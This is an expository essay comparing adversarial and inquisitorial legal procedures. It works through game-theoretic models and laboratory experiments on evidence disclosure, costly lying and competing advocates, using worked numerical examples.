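In Gentzkow and Kamenica's criminal trial, both lawyers could order any test for free. In a real case, somebody has to look for the evidence and pay for the search, and legal systems differ over who that should be. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) describes the two main models. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge investigates the facts, directs the collection of evidence and shapes the case. In an adversarial procedure, the parties define the dispute, investigate it and present their own cases, while the judge stays neutral and mostly passive. France and Germany lean towards the inquisitorial model and Britain and the United States towards the adversarial one, but every legal system mixes the two.

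A party who investigates on his own behalf will hide any evidence that hurts his case. A judge has no reason to hide anything, but she may not know where to look or may not look very hard.

### What a judge can learn from silence

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates a dispute herself with one who invites the two parties to make their cases. The parties' evidence is verifiable, but either may have none. Shin found that the adversarial procedure is strictly better, even if the arbitrator's own investigations would leave her as well informed, on average, as the parties.

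Suppose a driver claims that a garage ruined his engine, and the arbitrator thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. The driver still has the engine, so if the garage is at fault, he can prove it nine times out of ten. The garage keeps poor records, so if it is not at fault, it can prove that only three times out of ten. In 100 disputes like this, one side proves the truth in 60, and both sides are silent in the other 40. The garage is at fault in only 5 of those 40, because the driver can usually prove fault when it exists. An arbitrator who understands this finds for the garage when both sides are silent, and makes 5 mistakes.

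Now suppose she sends her own investigator, who also finds the truth in 60 disputes out of 100, but is equally likely to find it whoever is right. When he finds nothing, she has no more reason to favor one side than the other, so she can only guess in the other 40 disputes, and makes 20 mistakes.

Finding for the garage when nobody proves anything puts the burden of proof on the driver, who is better able to meet it. Shin argues that the adversarial procedure is superior because it uses the burden of proof this way. The advantage in this example depends on one side being better informed. If each side could prove its case six times out of ten, the arbitrator would make 20 mistakes, the same number as with the investigator.

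In his 1996 working paper, Shin traced the advantage to increasing returns. The driver's ability to find proof does not help the arbitrator until it exceeds the garage's 30 per cent. Above that level, she makes five fewer mistakes for each additional ten percentage points.

Shin (1994) explained in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* that unravelling fails when nobody can verify how much a party knows. The arbitrator therefore has to judge how likely each side was to find proof. She also needs evidence that nobody can forge, a requirement that Shin himself regarded as an important limit on his result, according to *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021).

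### Two silences and a naive judge

A naive judge gets none of this benefit. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people accused of a crime are guilty. If the accused is guilty, the prosecutor can prove it with probability 0.9. If the accused is innocent, the defence can prove it with probability 0.3.

| | Someone proves the truth | Both sides are silent |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 54 | 6 |
| Innocent | 12 | 28 |

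Both sides are silent in 34 cases. A naive judge still thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of guilt in each of them, so she convicts all 34 defendants, including 28 who are innocent. A judge who reads silence correctly puts the chance of guilt at 6 in 34, or about 18 per cent, so she acquits them all, including the 6 who are guilty.

The naive judge would do better with an inquisitorial procedure. Suppose an investigator finds the truth in 66 cases out of 100, as often as the parties do between them, and is equally likely to find it whether the accused is guilty or innocent. The judge convicts in the other 34 cases, and about 14 of those convicted are innocent, half as many mistakes as she makes with the parties. Ignoring the investigator's failure to find proof does no harm, because that failure is uninformative. For her, this example reverses Shin's ranking of the two procedures.

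Let π be the initial chance of guilt, *p* the prosecutor's chance of proving guilt and *d* the defence's chance of proving innocence. If π is above one half, the naive judge's rate of error is

(1 − π)(1 − *d*).

The prosecutor's ability does not appear in this formula, and the naive judge would convict the same people if he had no evidence at all. If the defence could prove innocence nine times out of ten, her mistakes would fall from 28 to 4. A judge who interprets silence correctly has an error rate of either π(1 − *p*) or (1 − π)(1 − *d*), whichever is smaller, so she can rely on the stronger side. The naive judge has to rely on the side she would rule against if she saw no evidence. Here that is the defence, the weaker side, so its resources limit the accuracy of her verdicts.

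A legal rule can spare the fact-finder from having to work out what silence means. If she must acquit unless the prosecutor proves guilt, she makes only 6 mistakes per 100 accused. But the rule is accurate here because the prosecutor is better equipped than the defence. If the defence could prove innocence with probability 0.9 and the prosecutor could prove guilt with probability 0.3, she would acquit 42 guilty people per 100 accused under the same rule. A society might still prefer the rule because it thinks convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

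### Paying people to search

These examples fix each side's chance of finding proof, but in practice that chance depends on how hard people look. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue that two advocates can be easier to motivate than one neutral investigator. They assume that pay can depend on the final decision but not directly on how hard anyone searched or what they found.

For example, a family court can give custody to the mother, the father or both. It chooses shared custody unless there is good evidence in favour of only one parent. Looking into either parent's case takes $1,000 worth of effort and produces good evidence 40 per cent of the time.

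Suppose the court hires one investigator and pays him only if its decision favours one parent. If it also paid him for shared custody, he could earn his fee by doing nothing. If he looks into one parent's case, he has a 40 per cent chance of being paid. If he looks into both, his chance is only 48 per cent, because he isn't paid when he finds evidence for both parents and it cancels out. The second search raises his chance by eight percentage points, so the fee must be $12,500 to justify the $1,000 of effort it takes. The court then pays an average of $6,000 for $2,000 worth of work.

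Now suppose each parent has an advocate, who is paid only if his client gets custody. Each advocate has a 24 per cent chance of winning if both search, and no chance if he doesn't search. A fee of about $4,170 is enough to persuade each to search, and the court pays $2,000 on average. If each search turned up evidence 60 per cent of the time, the advocates would still search, but no fee would persuade a single investigator to do both searches, because the second would lower his chance of being paid from 60 to 48 per cent.

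The single investigator also has a reason to hide evidence. If he finds good evidence for both parents, he can earn his fee by suppressing the evidence for one of them. An advocate hides evidence too, but the opposing advocate is looking for it.

*Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, extends this work to contracts in which pay depends on the information provided as well as the decision. It finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents, especially when they act as advocates.

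### Jurors who take the evidence at face value

More searching for evidence helps a naive jury only if the evidence it sees is representative overall. In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) study a jury that starts with a bias and treats evidence selected by the parties as a random sample. The parties pay to produce statistical evidence and present only some of it. The jury still reaches the decision it would make with full information, as long as both parties choose to produce evidence.

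Suppose homeowners sue a builder, and the damages are $64,000 times the share of his roofs that leak. Three quarters of them leak. Each inspection costs the side that orders it $1,000. The homeowners show the jury only leaking roofs, and the builder shows only sound ones. The jury assumes that the share of leaking roofs among those it sees is the share among all his roofs.

The homeowners need four inspections to find three leaking roofs, so each leaking roof costs them $1,333 on average. The builder needs four inspections to find one sound roof, which costs him $4,000. Each side adds roofs until the next one would cost more than it would gain from the change in the award. If *H* is the number of leaking roofs shown, *T* the number of sound ones, *S* the amount at stake, *c* the cost of an inspection and *p* the true share that leak, the two sides stop when

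*ST*/(*H* + *T*)² = *c*/*p* and *SH*/(*H* + *T*)² = *c*/(1 − *p*).

Dividing the second equation by the first gives *H*/*T* = *p*/(1 − *p*), the true ratio of leaking to sound roofs. Here the homeowners show 9 leaking roofs, the builder shows 3 sound ones, and the jury awards $48,000. The award is correct even though the jurors know nothing about how the parties chose the roofs, because leaking roofs are more common than sound ones and therefore easier to find.

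Competition between advocates also corrects a moderate bias. If the jurors distrust builders and start as if they had seen four leaking roofs, the homeowners show 5 instead of 9 and the award doesn't change. But if the jurors start as if they had seen twelve, the homeowners have no reason to show any. The builder then has reason to show only 2, and the jury awards about $55,000. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* concludes that criticisms of juries for bias or reliance on rules of thumb may be overstated.

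The result is less reassuring when the parties can't look for more evidence. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), two opposed advocates each have a fixed pool of evidence, and the receiver averages whatever they show her. In equilibrium, one advocate shows his items above the final average and the other shows his items below it. Suppose the homeowners have repair estimates of $80,000, $70,000 and $30,000, while the builder has a single estimate of $40,000. The homeowners hide their $30,000 estimate, so the receiver averages the other three and gets about $63,000. The average of all four is $55,000. If the builder had shown nothing, the homeowners would have shown only the $80,000 estimate, so his evidence reduces the error in the award but doesn't eliminate it.

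*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that uses the most favourable piece of evidence from each side with one that averages a neutral sample. Neither is always more accurate. Suppose ten surveyors value a house, and a court either takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest valuations or averages all ten. If each valuation is equally likely to be wrong by any amount up to $10,000 in either direction, the midpoint has a typical error of about $1,200 and the average about $1,800. If most errors are small but a few are very large, the average is better, because one very large error shifts the midpoint much more than the average.

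### Experiments with attorneys and judges

These arguments are hard to test in real courts. Murray, in *A Comparative Law Experiment*, notes that there is little data on how the two systems handle the same or similar cases, and that differences in law and legal culture complicate any comparison. Much of the evidence therefore comes from laboratory experiments.

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a criminal case. The issue was whether a man who had stabbed his friend during a fight had acted in justified self-defence. The students had five opportunities to buy facts about the case, with each new fact costing more than the last, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

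Half the students were advocates, who represented one of the two men and were told they would earn more if he won. The other half were neutral attorneys, who were asked to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision and whose pay did not depend on the verdict. The researchers told each student whether the opposing attorney was an advocate or neutral. They arranged for 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student bought to favour his side.

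Advocates searched harder than neutral attorneys only when few of the facts favoured their client. When at least half did, the two groups bought about the same number of facts. When only a quarter did, advocates bought 26 on average and neutral attorneys bought 20. The advocates then passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while neutral attorneys passed on a representative selection.

The researchers paired the students' choices to see what would have reached the judge in each kind of proceeding.

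| Attorneys | 25% of discovered facts favour the party | 50% favour the party | 75% favour the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral attorneys | About 25% of presented facts | About 50% | About 75% |
| An advocate for the party and a neutral attorney | About 33% | About 60% | About 88% |
| Two advocates | About 36% | About 50% | About 64% |

A single advocate always shifted the evidence towards his client. A second advocate removed this bias when the facts were balanced, but when they were not, the two together made the weaker case look stronger than it was. The difference in how hard they searched is enough to explain this. The advocate with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, and the one with the stronger case bought 17. Since a quarter of the facts favoured the weaker side, these purchases would have included about 7 facts favourable to the weaker side and 13 favourable to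 the stronger. If each advocate had presented only his favourable facts, the weaker side would have supplied about 35 per cent of the total instead of 25 per cent.

In the roof example, by contrast, both sides inspect 12 roofs, and the jury sees the right proportion of leaks. A naive judge who counted the facts from Lind's two advocates would think the weaker case was better than it was. Lind and colleagues suggest that the extra search can correct for chance if the first facts found are unrepresentative. But if those facts are representative, the judge won't see the full strength of the better case. They also found that about 18 to 20 separate facts reached the judge in every kind of proceeding, with no reliable difference between them.

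The experiment covered only the search for evidence and its presentation. No judge decided the case, so the results don't show which procedure leads to more accurate verdicts. Each result for pairs also comes from only five to ten pairs of students.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) compared adversarial proceedings, which the parties control, with inquisitorial proceedings, which the judge controls. They measured accuracy and how often hidden facts came out. The inquisitorial procedure did relatively better when information was private, and the adversarial procedure did relatively better when information was correlated, meaning that what one party knew was related to what the other knew.

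This fits the theorem's premise that both advocates know the facts. If only the seller of a car knows it was once in a crash, the buyer's lawyer may not think to ask about a crash, and a judge who questions the seller about the car's history may do better. But if the buyer's mechanic has noticed signs of a repair, the lawyer knows what to ask and has more reason than the judge to keep asking.

In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000, published in 2004) studied cases in which the decisive facts did not come out, the situation Shin's argument addresses. The people deciding the cases did not draw the inferences from silence that Shin had assumed. Those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined to divide the amount at stake equally than those in the inquisitorial one.

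Equal division can cancel the advantage that Shin found. If the arbitrator in the garage dispute splits the money whenever both sides are silent, she is wrong by half the amount at stake in 40 disputes out of 100, so her average error is 20 per cent of that amount. The average error would be 5 per cent if she used Shin's reasoning, and 20 per cent if she relied on the neutral investigator, whether she split the money or guessed.

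### Wasted effort and unequal resources

The economist Gordon Tullock objected that adversarial litigation wastes effort, because each side spends money to offset the other's spending, and one side is often paying to mislead the court. In the roof case, for example, each side spends $12,000, a total of $24,000 on a dispute over $64,000. If ten times as much were at stake, they would spend ten times as much and the jury would reach the same conclusion about the roofs.

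*Rent-Seeking through Litigation* (Parisi 2002) models litigation as a contest in which both parties choose how much effort to put in, and treats the choice between adversarial and inquisitorial procedure as a matter of degree. Suppose the jury in the roof case based half of the damages on a court inspector's report and half on the parties' evidence. The parties would then compete over only $32,000, and each would inspect 6 roofs instead of 12. If the inspector found the correct share, the award would still be $48,000.

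Some of the duplication may be justified. In Palumbo's *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition* (2000), the judge may be biased. If the parties gather the evidence, one of them will always be able and willing to challenge an abusive decision. Alternatively, a neutral investigator can gather it while rigid rules restrict the judge. Such rules are easier to enforce but ignore some relevant circumstances. Palumbo finds that the parties should gather the evidence when a search is very likely to succeed, because neither can then hide much from the other, whereas a neutral investigator is better when searches often fail.

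Unequal resources are a more serious problem for a naive jury than waste. Suppose the homeowners have to pay $3,000 for each inspection, while the builder's own staff can do one for $1,000. Leaking roofs are three times as common as sound ones, but each inspection costs the homeowners three times as much, so the two sides show the jury equal numbers of roofs. The jury concludes that half the roofs leak and awards $32,000 instead of $48,000. Both sides have produced evidence, as Froeb and Kobayashi require, but the jury is wrong because the number of leaking roofs it sees depends on the homeowners' inspection costs as well as on how common leaks are.

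Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, model both procedures and find that any given level of justice costs society less under the adversarial one. But the inquisitorial procedure may be better because the state controls all spending on investigation. Under the adversarial procedure, that spending depends mainly on what individuals can afford, which can lead to large inequalities.

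### Disclosure duties, court experts and cross-examination

One remedy is to make the stronger side share its evidence. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to give the defence important evidence that favours the accused. In the criminal example, the naive judge convicts 28 innocent people out of every 100 accused because the defence can't prove their innocence. If the prosecutor had the missing proof in half of these cases and had to hand it over, the judge would convict only 14 of the 28.

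A duty to disclose doesn't oblige anyone to search. A prosecutor who expects a laboratory test to help the defence may decide not to order it. Funding the defence avoids this problem. If the defence could prove innocence 65 per cent of the time instead of 30, the judge would again convict 14 innocent people. Giving the same money to the prosecutor would not change the judge's verdicts.

The court can also appoint its own expert. If the expert discovered the truth in half of the cases where both sides were silent, the naive judge's mistakes would fall from 28 to 14, and those of the judge who reads silence correctly would fall from 6 to 3. These figures assume that the parties present the same evidence as before, but they may not if presenting it takes money or effort.

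Cross-examination, in which one side's lawyer questions the other side's witnesses, can help the court when that lawyer has no evidence of his own. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026), the lawyer asks questions to persuade the court that the other side is withholding something. The court draws correct inferences, but questioning is imperfect and may make an honest witness seem like a liar.

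Suppose 100 plaintiffs each present a document that supports their claim, and 30 of them are hiding another document that would disprove it. Without cross-examination, the court finds for all 100 and makes 30 mistakes. The defendants' lawyers want as many plaintiffs as possible to lose, so they ask questions that discredit 20 of the dishonest plaintiffs and 20 of the honest ones. A discredited plaintiff is as likely to be honest as dishonest, and the court finds against him because he has the burden of proof. The court wrongly rejects 20 honest claims and wrongly accepts 10 dishonest ones, so it still makes 30 mistakes.

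Fluet and Lanzi find that cross-examination alone only shifts the risk of error from one party to the other, as in this example. It also makes plaintiffs less likely to win, which gives them less reason to look for evidence and leaves the court less well informed. The results improve if a plaintiff's own lawyer can question him again afterwards, which American lawyers call redirect examination. Suppose this restores the credibility of 15 of the honest plaintiffs and 5 of the dishonest ones. The court then wrongly rejects 5 claims and wrongly accepts 15, making 20 mistakes in all. Plaintiffs may still search less than they would without any cross-examination, so the overall effect depends on whether the reduction in mistakes outweighs the loss of evidence.

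Some proposals combine the two procedures. American colleges have argued over whether students accused of sexual assault should be able to cross-examine their accusers. Supporters said the accused had a right to a fair process, and opponents feared that fewer victims would come forward. Fluet and Lanzi describe a compromise in which the accused submits questions to a neutral examiner, who asks the questions most likely to clarify the case.

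## When advocates can distort the facts

Most of the models so far assume that a party can hide evidence but not forge it. In practice, much of what advocates present lies between proof and bare assertion. A developer can commission a flattering traffic survey, and a newspaper can report a crowd of 2,000 as 10,000. How much advocates distort the facts depends partly on what they lose by doing so.

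Let *k* be the penalty for moving a claim one point further from the truth. If *k* is infinite, nobody lies, and the theorem about opposed advocates holds. If *k* is zero, advocates can exaggerate without penalty. In between, an advocate may gain from small exaggerations but not from large ones, because a bigger lie takes more work to support and is more likely to damage his reputation.

The definition of a naive receiver covers how she treats proof and silence, but not how she treats unproved claims. She may ignore them or take them at face value. If advocates can claim anything without penalty, neither response helps her. Suppose a judge must award damages between 0 and 100. If she ignores unproved claims, she awards 50. If she takes both parties' claims at face value and averages them, the claimant says 100, the respondent says 0, and she again awards 50, whatever the harm.

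### Free talk

A receiver who reasons about the speakers' motives can do better. Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a decision maker who consults two fully informed experts in turn. She never gains by consulting both if they are biased in the same direction, but always does if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, she can't learn the whole truth in every case unless the experts can also reply to each other.

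Battaglini (2002) showed that two experts can reveal everything, however biased they are, if the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose a council must set budgets for roads and schools, and the right amounts are $40 million and $60 million. A builder wants the council to spend $10 million more than the right amount on each. A haulier wants it to spend $10 million more than the right amount on roads and $10 million less on schools. Each prefers budgets closer to his ideal.

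The builder's ideal budget is $50 million for roads and $70 million for schools, so he agrees with the council that schools should get $20 million more than roads. The haulier's ideal is $50 million for each, so he agrees with the council that the total should be $100 million. The council asks the builder only about the difference and the haulier only about the total. Both tell the truth, so the council can work out the right budgets. But it has to know the direction of each expert's bias to choose these questions. If it asked each expert for a budget and averaged the answers, both would exaggerate.

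Yes-or-no decisions leave less room for this. In the quarry example, the net benefit to the town, θ, is equally likely to be anything from −50 to 50. The developer wants the quarry if θ is above −40, and the residents' group wants it if θ is above 10. If the parties can say anything without penalty, the most the council can learn is whether both want the quarry, neither does, or they disagree. If they disagree, θ is between −40 and 10 and averages −15, so the council refuses. It is wrong only when θ is between 0 and 10, which happens 10 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent if it hears only the developer.

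To achieve this, the council has to know at what point each party changes its mind. A council that ignored unproved claims would be wrong half the time. If the developer wanted every quarry and the residents wanted none, they would always disagree, and even a sophisticated council would learn nothing.

### Lies that cost more as they grow

Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, examines the intermediate case. Two senders with opposed biases know the state, and each reports a figure for it. The receiver then chooses between two actions. A false report lowers the sender's payoff, and the loss grows with the report's distance from the truth.

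A sender's reach is the most distant claim that is worth its cost. It is the furthest report *r* for which

*u*(θ) = *kC*(*r*, θ),

where *u*(θ) is what he gains from his preferred decision and *kC*(*r*, θ) is the cost of reporting *r* when the truth is θ. Suppose now that a permit is worth $20,000 to the developer and a refusal is worth $20,000 to the residents, whatever θ is, and that each point of exaggeration costs $1,000. Each party's reach is then 20 points from the truth.

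If only the developer reports, the result depends on how sceptical the council is. If the council permits the quarry whenever he claims a benefit of at least 0, it is wrong when θ is between −20 and 0, which is 20 per cent of the time. If it demands a claim of at least 10, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If it demands 20, it is never wrong, because the developer will claim that much only if the true benefit is at least 0. He still exaggerates when the benefit is between 0 and 20, but the higher threshold allows for this.

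Now suppose both parties report to a council that takes their claims at face value and permits the quarry if the average of the two claims is at least 0. The council then sides with whoever makes the more extreme claim. If θ is −15 and the residents say so, the developer would have to claim 15 to win, which would cost him $30,000, so he tells the truth. The residents also tell the truth, because they have already won. Both parties are truthful whenever θ is below −10 or above 10.

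When θ is closer to zero, the parties have to be unpredictable. If the developer always told the same lie, the residents would claim a loss slightly larger than the benefit he claimed. If the residents always did that, he would save his money and tell the truth. When θ is −5, each party tells the truth half the time. The rest of the time, the developer claims a benefit between 5 and 15, and the residents claim a loss between 5 and 15. The council then wrongly permits the quarry in 37.5 per cent of all cases where θ is −5. Over all values of θ, it is wrong about 7 per cent of the time.

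Vaccari finds this pattern in general. Both senders tell the truth in extreme states, even though they want opposite decisions. Near the receiver's threshold, they mix truth with lies. If each additional point of distortion costs more than the last, a sender who lies is more likely to tell a large lie than a small one. The receiver can't ignore the reports, because if the senders expected her to, they would save money by telling the truth, and she would then benefit from listening.

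In other equilibria the receiver never makes a mistake, but Vaccari argues that these are implausible. For example, the council could demand a claim of 20 from the developer while the residents always told the truth. It would then have to refuse a quarry when both parties said the benefit was 15, even though the residents would never overstate the benefit.

Vaccari's receiver is supposed to make the best use of both reports, which means siding with the more extreme claim when the two senders are in similar positions. The quarry example casts doubt on this. With the parties' reports unchanged, a council that ignored the residents and granted a permit whenever the developer claimed a benefit would be wrong 5 per cent of the time instead of 7. The model still describes how opposed parties treat a council that they know will take the midpoint of their claims, which is the more useful case for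 studying a naive receiver.

### When the opponent helps

Using this model, Sanesi and Vaccari find that a sufficiently sceptical receiver does not gain by hearing a second, opposed source. A council that demands a claim of 20 from the developer makes no mistakes, so switching to a contest between him and the residents cannot improve its decisions and may worsen them.

Sanesi and Vaccari mainly compare the contest with a less sceptical council, like the one that demands a claim of 10. Developers who claim exactly 10 have true benefits anywhere between −10 and 10, so the council is indifferent. If the council demanded 15, developers who claimed exactly 15 would have an average benefit of 5, but the council would have to refuse a developer who claimed 14.9. Sanesi and Vaccari rule out sudden jumps like this. Compared with the council that demands 10, hearing both parties reduces mistakes from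 10 to 7 per cent. Although they rely on Vaccari's account of the receiver, their ranking holds in this example.

They also show that the receiver gains from hearing the second source, whatever his bias, if that source would lose enough by lying. He then limits the first source's distortions and adds few of his own. If he would lose little by lying, his own distortions may cancel the benefit.

A council that takes claims at face value may do worse with an opponent who can lie freely than with no opponent at all. In the quarry example, suppose that claims must stay between −50 and 50, and that the developer's lies still cost $1,000 a point.

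| Who reports | Cost of the residents' lies | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | – | 20% |
| Both | Nothing | 30% |
| Both | The same as the developer's | 7% |
| Both | Too high for any lie | 10% |

If the residents can lie for free, they always claim a loss of 50. The developer has to claim a benefit of 50 to win, which is worthwhile for him only if the true benefit is at least 30. The council therefore refuses every quarry with a benefit between 0 and 30.

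If the residents can't lie at all, the developer can still prevail over them whenever the true loss is 10 or less. A council that knew the residents couldn't lie would ignore him, follow them and never be wrong. Sanesi and Vaccari's receiver makes this kind of adjustment because she knows each source's bias and cost of lying. A naive council gives both parties equal weight, so it loses part of the benefit of having an honest one.

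As with hard evidence, better decisions for the receiver may reduce total welfare. In this model, total welfare also counts the senders' lying costs, so a mistaken permit raises it only if the net gain to the three parties exceeds the cost of the developer's exaggerations. Sanesi and Vaccari show that a mistaken permit can raise total welfare if the cost of a lie rises with the square of its size, the developer's bias is more than three times as strong as the residents', and lying is costly enough.

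The benefit may be small. In the numerical example, the first sender is eight times as biased as the second. For every $100 the three parties together gain from the mistaken decisions, he spends about $85 on lying, and the net gain is about 0.2 per cent of total welfare. If the opponent is at least as biased as the first sender and his lies are expensive enough, hearing him improves both the receiver's decisions and total welfare.

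### An experiment with costly lies

In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) tested the model with 192 students at the University of Trento. The students played 30 rounds in groups of three, with new groups each round. In each group, two senders saw a number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero, and a decision maker guessed whether it was positive or negative. The decision maker earned 600 points for a right guess and 200 for a wrong one. One sender earned 800 extra points if the decision maker guessed positive, and the other earned the same bonus if the guess was negative.

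A sender could report any number in the range, but he lost about 8 points for each unit of distortion, which gave him a reach of 96. In one treatment, both senders reported. In the other, only the sender who wanted a positive guess reported, while his opponent watched.

| | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses overall | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Correct guesses when the number was positive | 81% | 75% |
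| Correct guesses when the number was negative | 64% | 73% |
| Points spent on lies per group and round | 86 | 182 |

Adding the opponent made the mistakes less one-sided but hardly less frequent. Decision makers did not earn significantly more with two senders than with one. The sender who always reported earned about 58 points less per round, and his opponent earned about 42 less. The first sender spent about as much on lies as before but persuaded people less often, and the opponent now paid for lies of his own.

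When the two reports had the same sign, decision makers were right 95 per cent of the time. When the signs differed, they were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. So the opponent was least useful when the reports disagreed, which is when decision makers most needed help.

An opponent also had less to correct than theory suggested. In the least informative equilibrium, a lone sender reports a positive number 95 per cent of the time when the true number is negative. The students did this only 39 per cent of the time, perhaps because they disliked lying. Albertazzi and colleagues' calculations of decision makers' earnings imply that accuracy would rise from 53 per cent in this equilibrium to 62 per cent in Vaccari's equilibrium with two senders. Actual accuracy was above 62 per cent even with a lone sender.

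The equilibrium figures raise the same doubt as the quarry example. They imply that a decision maker who ignored the second sender and followed the sign of the first sender's report would be right 70 per cent of the time, which is better than 62 per cent.

Only 32 people made the decisions in each treatment, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from competition. But it does show that competition doesn't automatically help when both senders know the truth and can pay to distort it. Albertazzi and colleagues see their findings as partial support for Tullock's complaint that adversarial procedures waste resources.

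### Messages that jam each other

Two exaggerated claims can jam each other, meaning that the receiver can't tell how far each one is from the truth. Suppose a claimant says the harm is 70 and the respondent says it is 20. If the claimant has overstated the harm by 25 and the respondent has understated it by 25, the true harm is 45. If they are off by 10 and 40 instead, the true harm is 60. A judge who takes the midpoint, 45, is right in the first case and 15 too low in the second.

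Minozzi and Woon studied competing senders in several experiments where lying carried no penalty. In their 2016 experiment, two senders reported at the same time, and the receiver did not know their biases. According to Albertazzi and colleagues, the senders conveyed more information than theory predicted and came close to full revelation. This suggests that claims may remain useful even when the receiver can't be sure how biased each sender is.

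In Minozzi and Woon's 2019 experiment, senders spoke in turn, and adding a second sender did not lead to better-informed decisions. *Welfare in Experimental News Markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2022) reports that Minozzi and Woon argued that lone senders may already have revealed more than theory predicted, which would leave a competitor little to add. Battaglini and colleagues also found no improvement in a 2019 experiment, although their senders reported simultaneously.

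Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) found that two senders conveyed more information than one sender did. The decision had several dimensions, as in Battaglini's theory, so the receiver could combine the information that each sender had reason to report truthfully.

Competition can also make receivers more trusting. Agranov and colleagues (2023) studied sellers who each knew the quality of their own product and suffered a cost when they lied. With competition, sellers lied more often and buyers believed them more readily, so both groups did worse.

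### Making lies expensive

A competing advocate can make up for a listener's lack of scepticism only to the extent that lies are expensive or somebody can check them. Suppose the town checks one quarry application in four and fines the developer $40,000 if he has lied. The expected fine is $10,000, which leaves him only $10,000 to spend on exaggeration, so he can exaggerate by at most 10 points instead of 20. If he is the only party to report, a council that takes his claims at face value is wrong 10 per cent of the time instead of 20. A fine of more than $80,000 would make every lie unprofitable.

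Sanesi and Vaccari therefore treat the number of sources and the accountability of each source as complements. They give the example of British broadcasting rules, which require news to be duly accurate as well as duly impartial. Additional sources can also make lies easier to detect. With at least three informed senders, truth-telling by all of them can be an equilibrium if they don't collude and the receiver doesn't let one dissenter overturn what the others agree on. This shows only that such an outcome is possible.

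A neutral investigator is another option. Shin had suspected that his case for adversarial procedure depended on evidence that nobody could forge, and Vaccari confirms that it did. Whenever lying has a finite cost, a sufficiently capable investigator gives the decision maker better information than the two parties do. For example, if an investigator discovered the quarry's true value 95 per cent of the time and the council guessed the rest of the time, the council would be wrong 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent when it splits the difference between the parties.

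If the town makes every lie unprofitable and requires the developer to report a figure, the council doesn't need to hear from the residents. But if the developer may stay silent, a naive council does need to hear from them, and it has reason to believe them because they would be fined for lying.

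## Laboratory tests of disclosure by competing senders

In the experiment by Albertazzi and colleagues, where senders could lie at a cost, adding a second sender hardly improved decision makers' guesses. Competition may help more when senders can hide evidence but can't forge it. Sheth and, separately, Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, found that senders disclose more under these rules when they compete. The two studies differ on whether receivers end up better off.

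### Two senders instead of one

Sheth recruited 173 people, mostly students, at the University of Nottingham to play 30 rounds of Jin and colleagues' game. In each round, a sender has a secret number from 1 to 5 and either proves it to a receiver or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number and is paid for accuracy, while the sender wants the guess to be high. Participants got no feedback between rounds.

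Each receiver faced one sender in one treatment and two senders, each with his own number, in the other. With two senders, she saw their messages side by side, guessed both numbers and named the sender she preferred. The computer then picked one sender for payment, choosing her favourite with 75 per cent probability. Her guess about that sender's number determined what she and that sender earned, and the other sender got nothing.

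| | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who revealed a 1 | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Senders who revealed a 2 | 24.6% | 41.3% |
| Senders who revealed a 3 | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| Senders who revealed a 4 | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Senders who revealed a 5 | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Average hidden number | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.29 | 2.23 |

The increases for 2s, 3s and 4s are statistically significant. When only one of the two senders revealed his number, receivers preferred him 97 per cent of the time, so silence put a sender's payment at risk. Fear of greater scepticism does not explain the increases. When Sheth asked senders what receivers would guess after silence, their answers implied an average of 2.21 with one sender and 2.18 with two.

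Suppose a sender with a 2 expects the receiver to guess 2.25 if he stays silent. A lone sender would then earn about 28 points by staying silent and 17 by revealing the 2, a loss of 11 points. If he has a competitor who stays silent, his chance of being paid is one in two if he stays silent too, and three in four if he reveals the 2 and the receiver prefers him for it. He then expects about 14 points from silence and 13 from revealing the 2, so disclosure lowers his expected earnings by only about 1 point.

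Receivers' guesses after silence hardly changed, but the hidden numbers were now lower, so the average overestimate rose from 0.44 to 0.62. Receivers also guessed about the same for a silent sender whether or not his competitor had revealed his number, although Sheth had expected them to be more suspicious of silence when the competitor had spoken.

Sheth used receivers' estimates of how often senders revealed each number to calculate what they believed the average hidden number to be. With one sender, this implied average was 1.99, close to the truth, but receivers guessed 2.29, so they didn't fully act on their own beliefs. With two senders, the implied average was 2.09 and the true one was about 1.6, so most of the error came from the beliefs themselves. Receivers who had solved at least one of three short reasoning puzzles believed the hidden numbers were about 0.45 lower than the other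 receivers did. Adding a second sender had no significant effect on these beliefs.

Practice helped somewhat, even without feedback. Guesses after silence fell by about half a point over the 30 rounds, but no faster with two senders than with one.

### Why receivers gained without becoming less naive

Receivers earned significantly more with two senders. Sheth attributes this mainly to the higher rate of disclosure, because receivers were almost always right about a number they had seen. They also benefited from choosing a sender, since they could favour one whose number they knew. When Sheth removed this advantage by giving equal weight to the guesses about both senders, the gain was only marginally significant.

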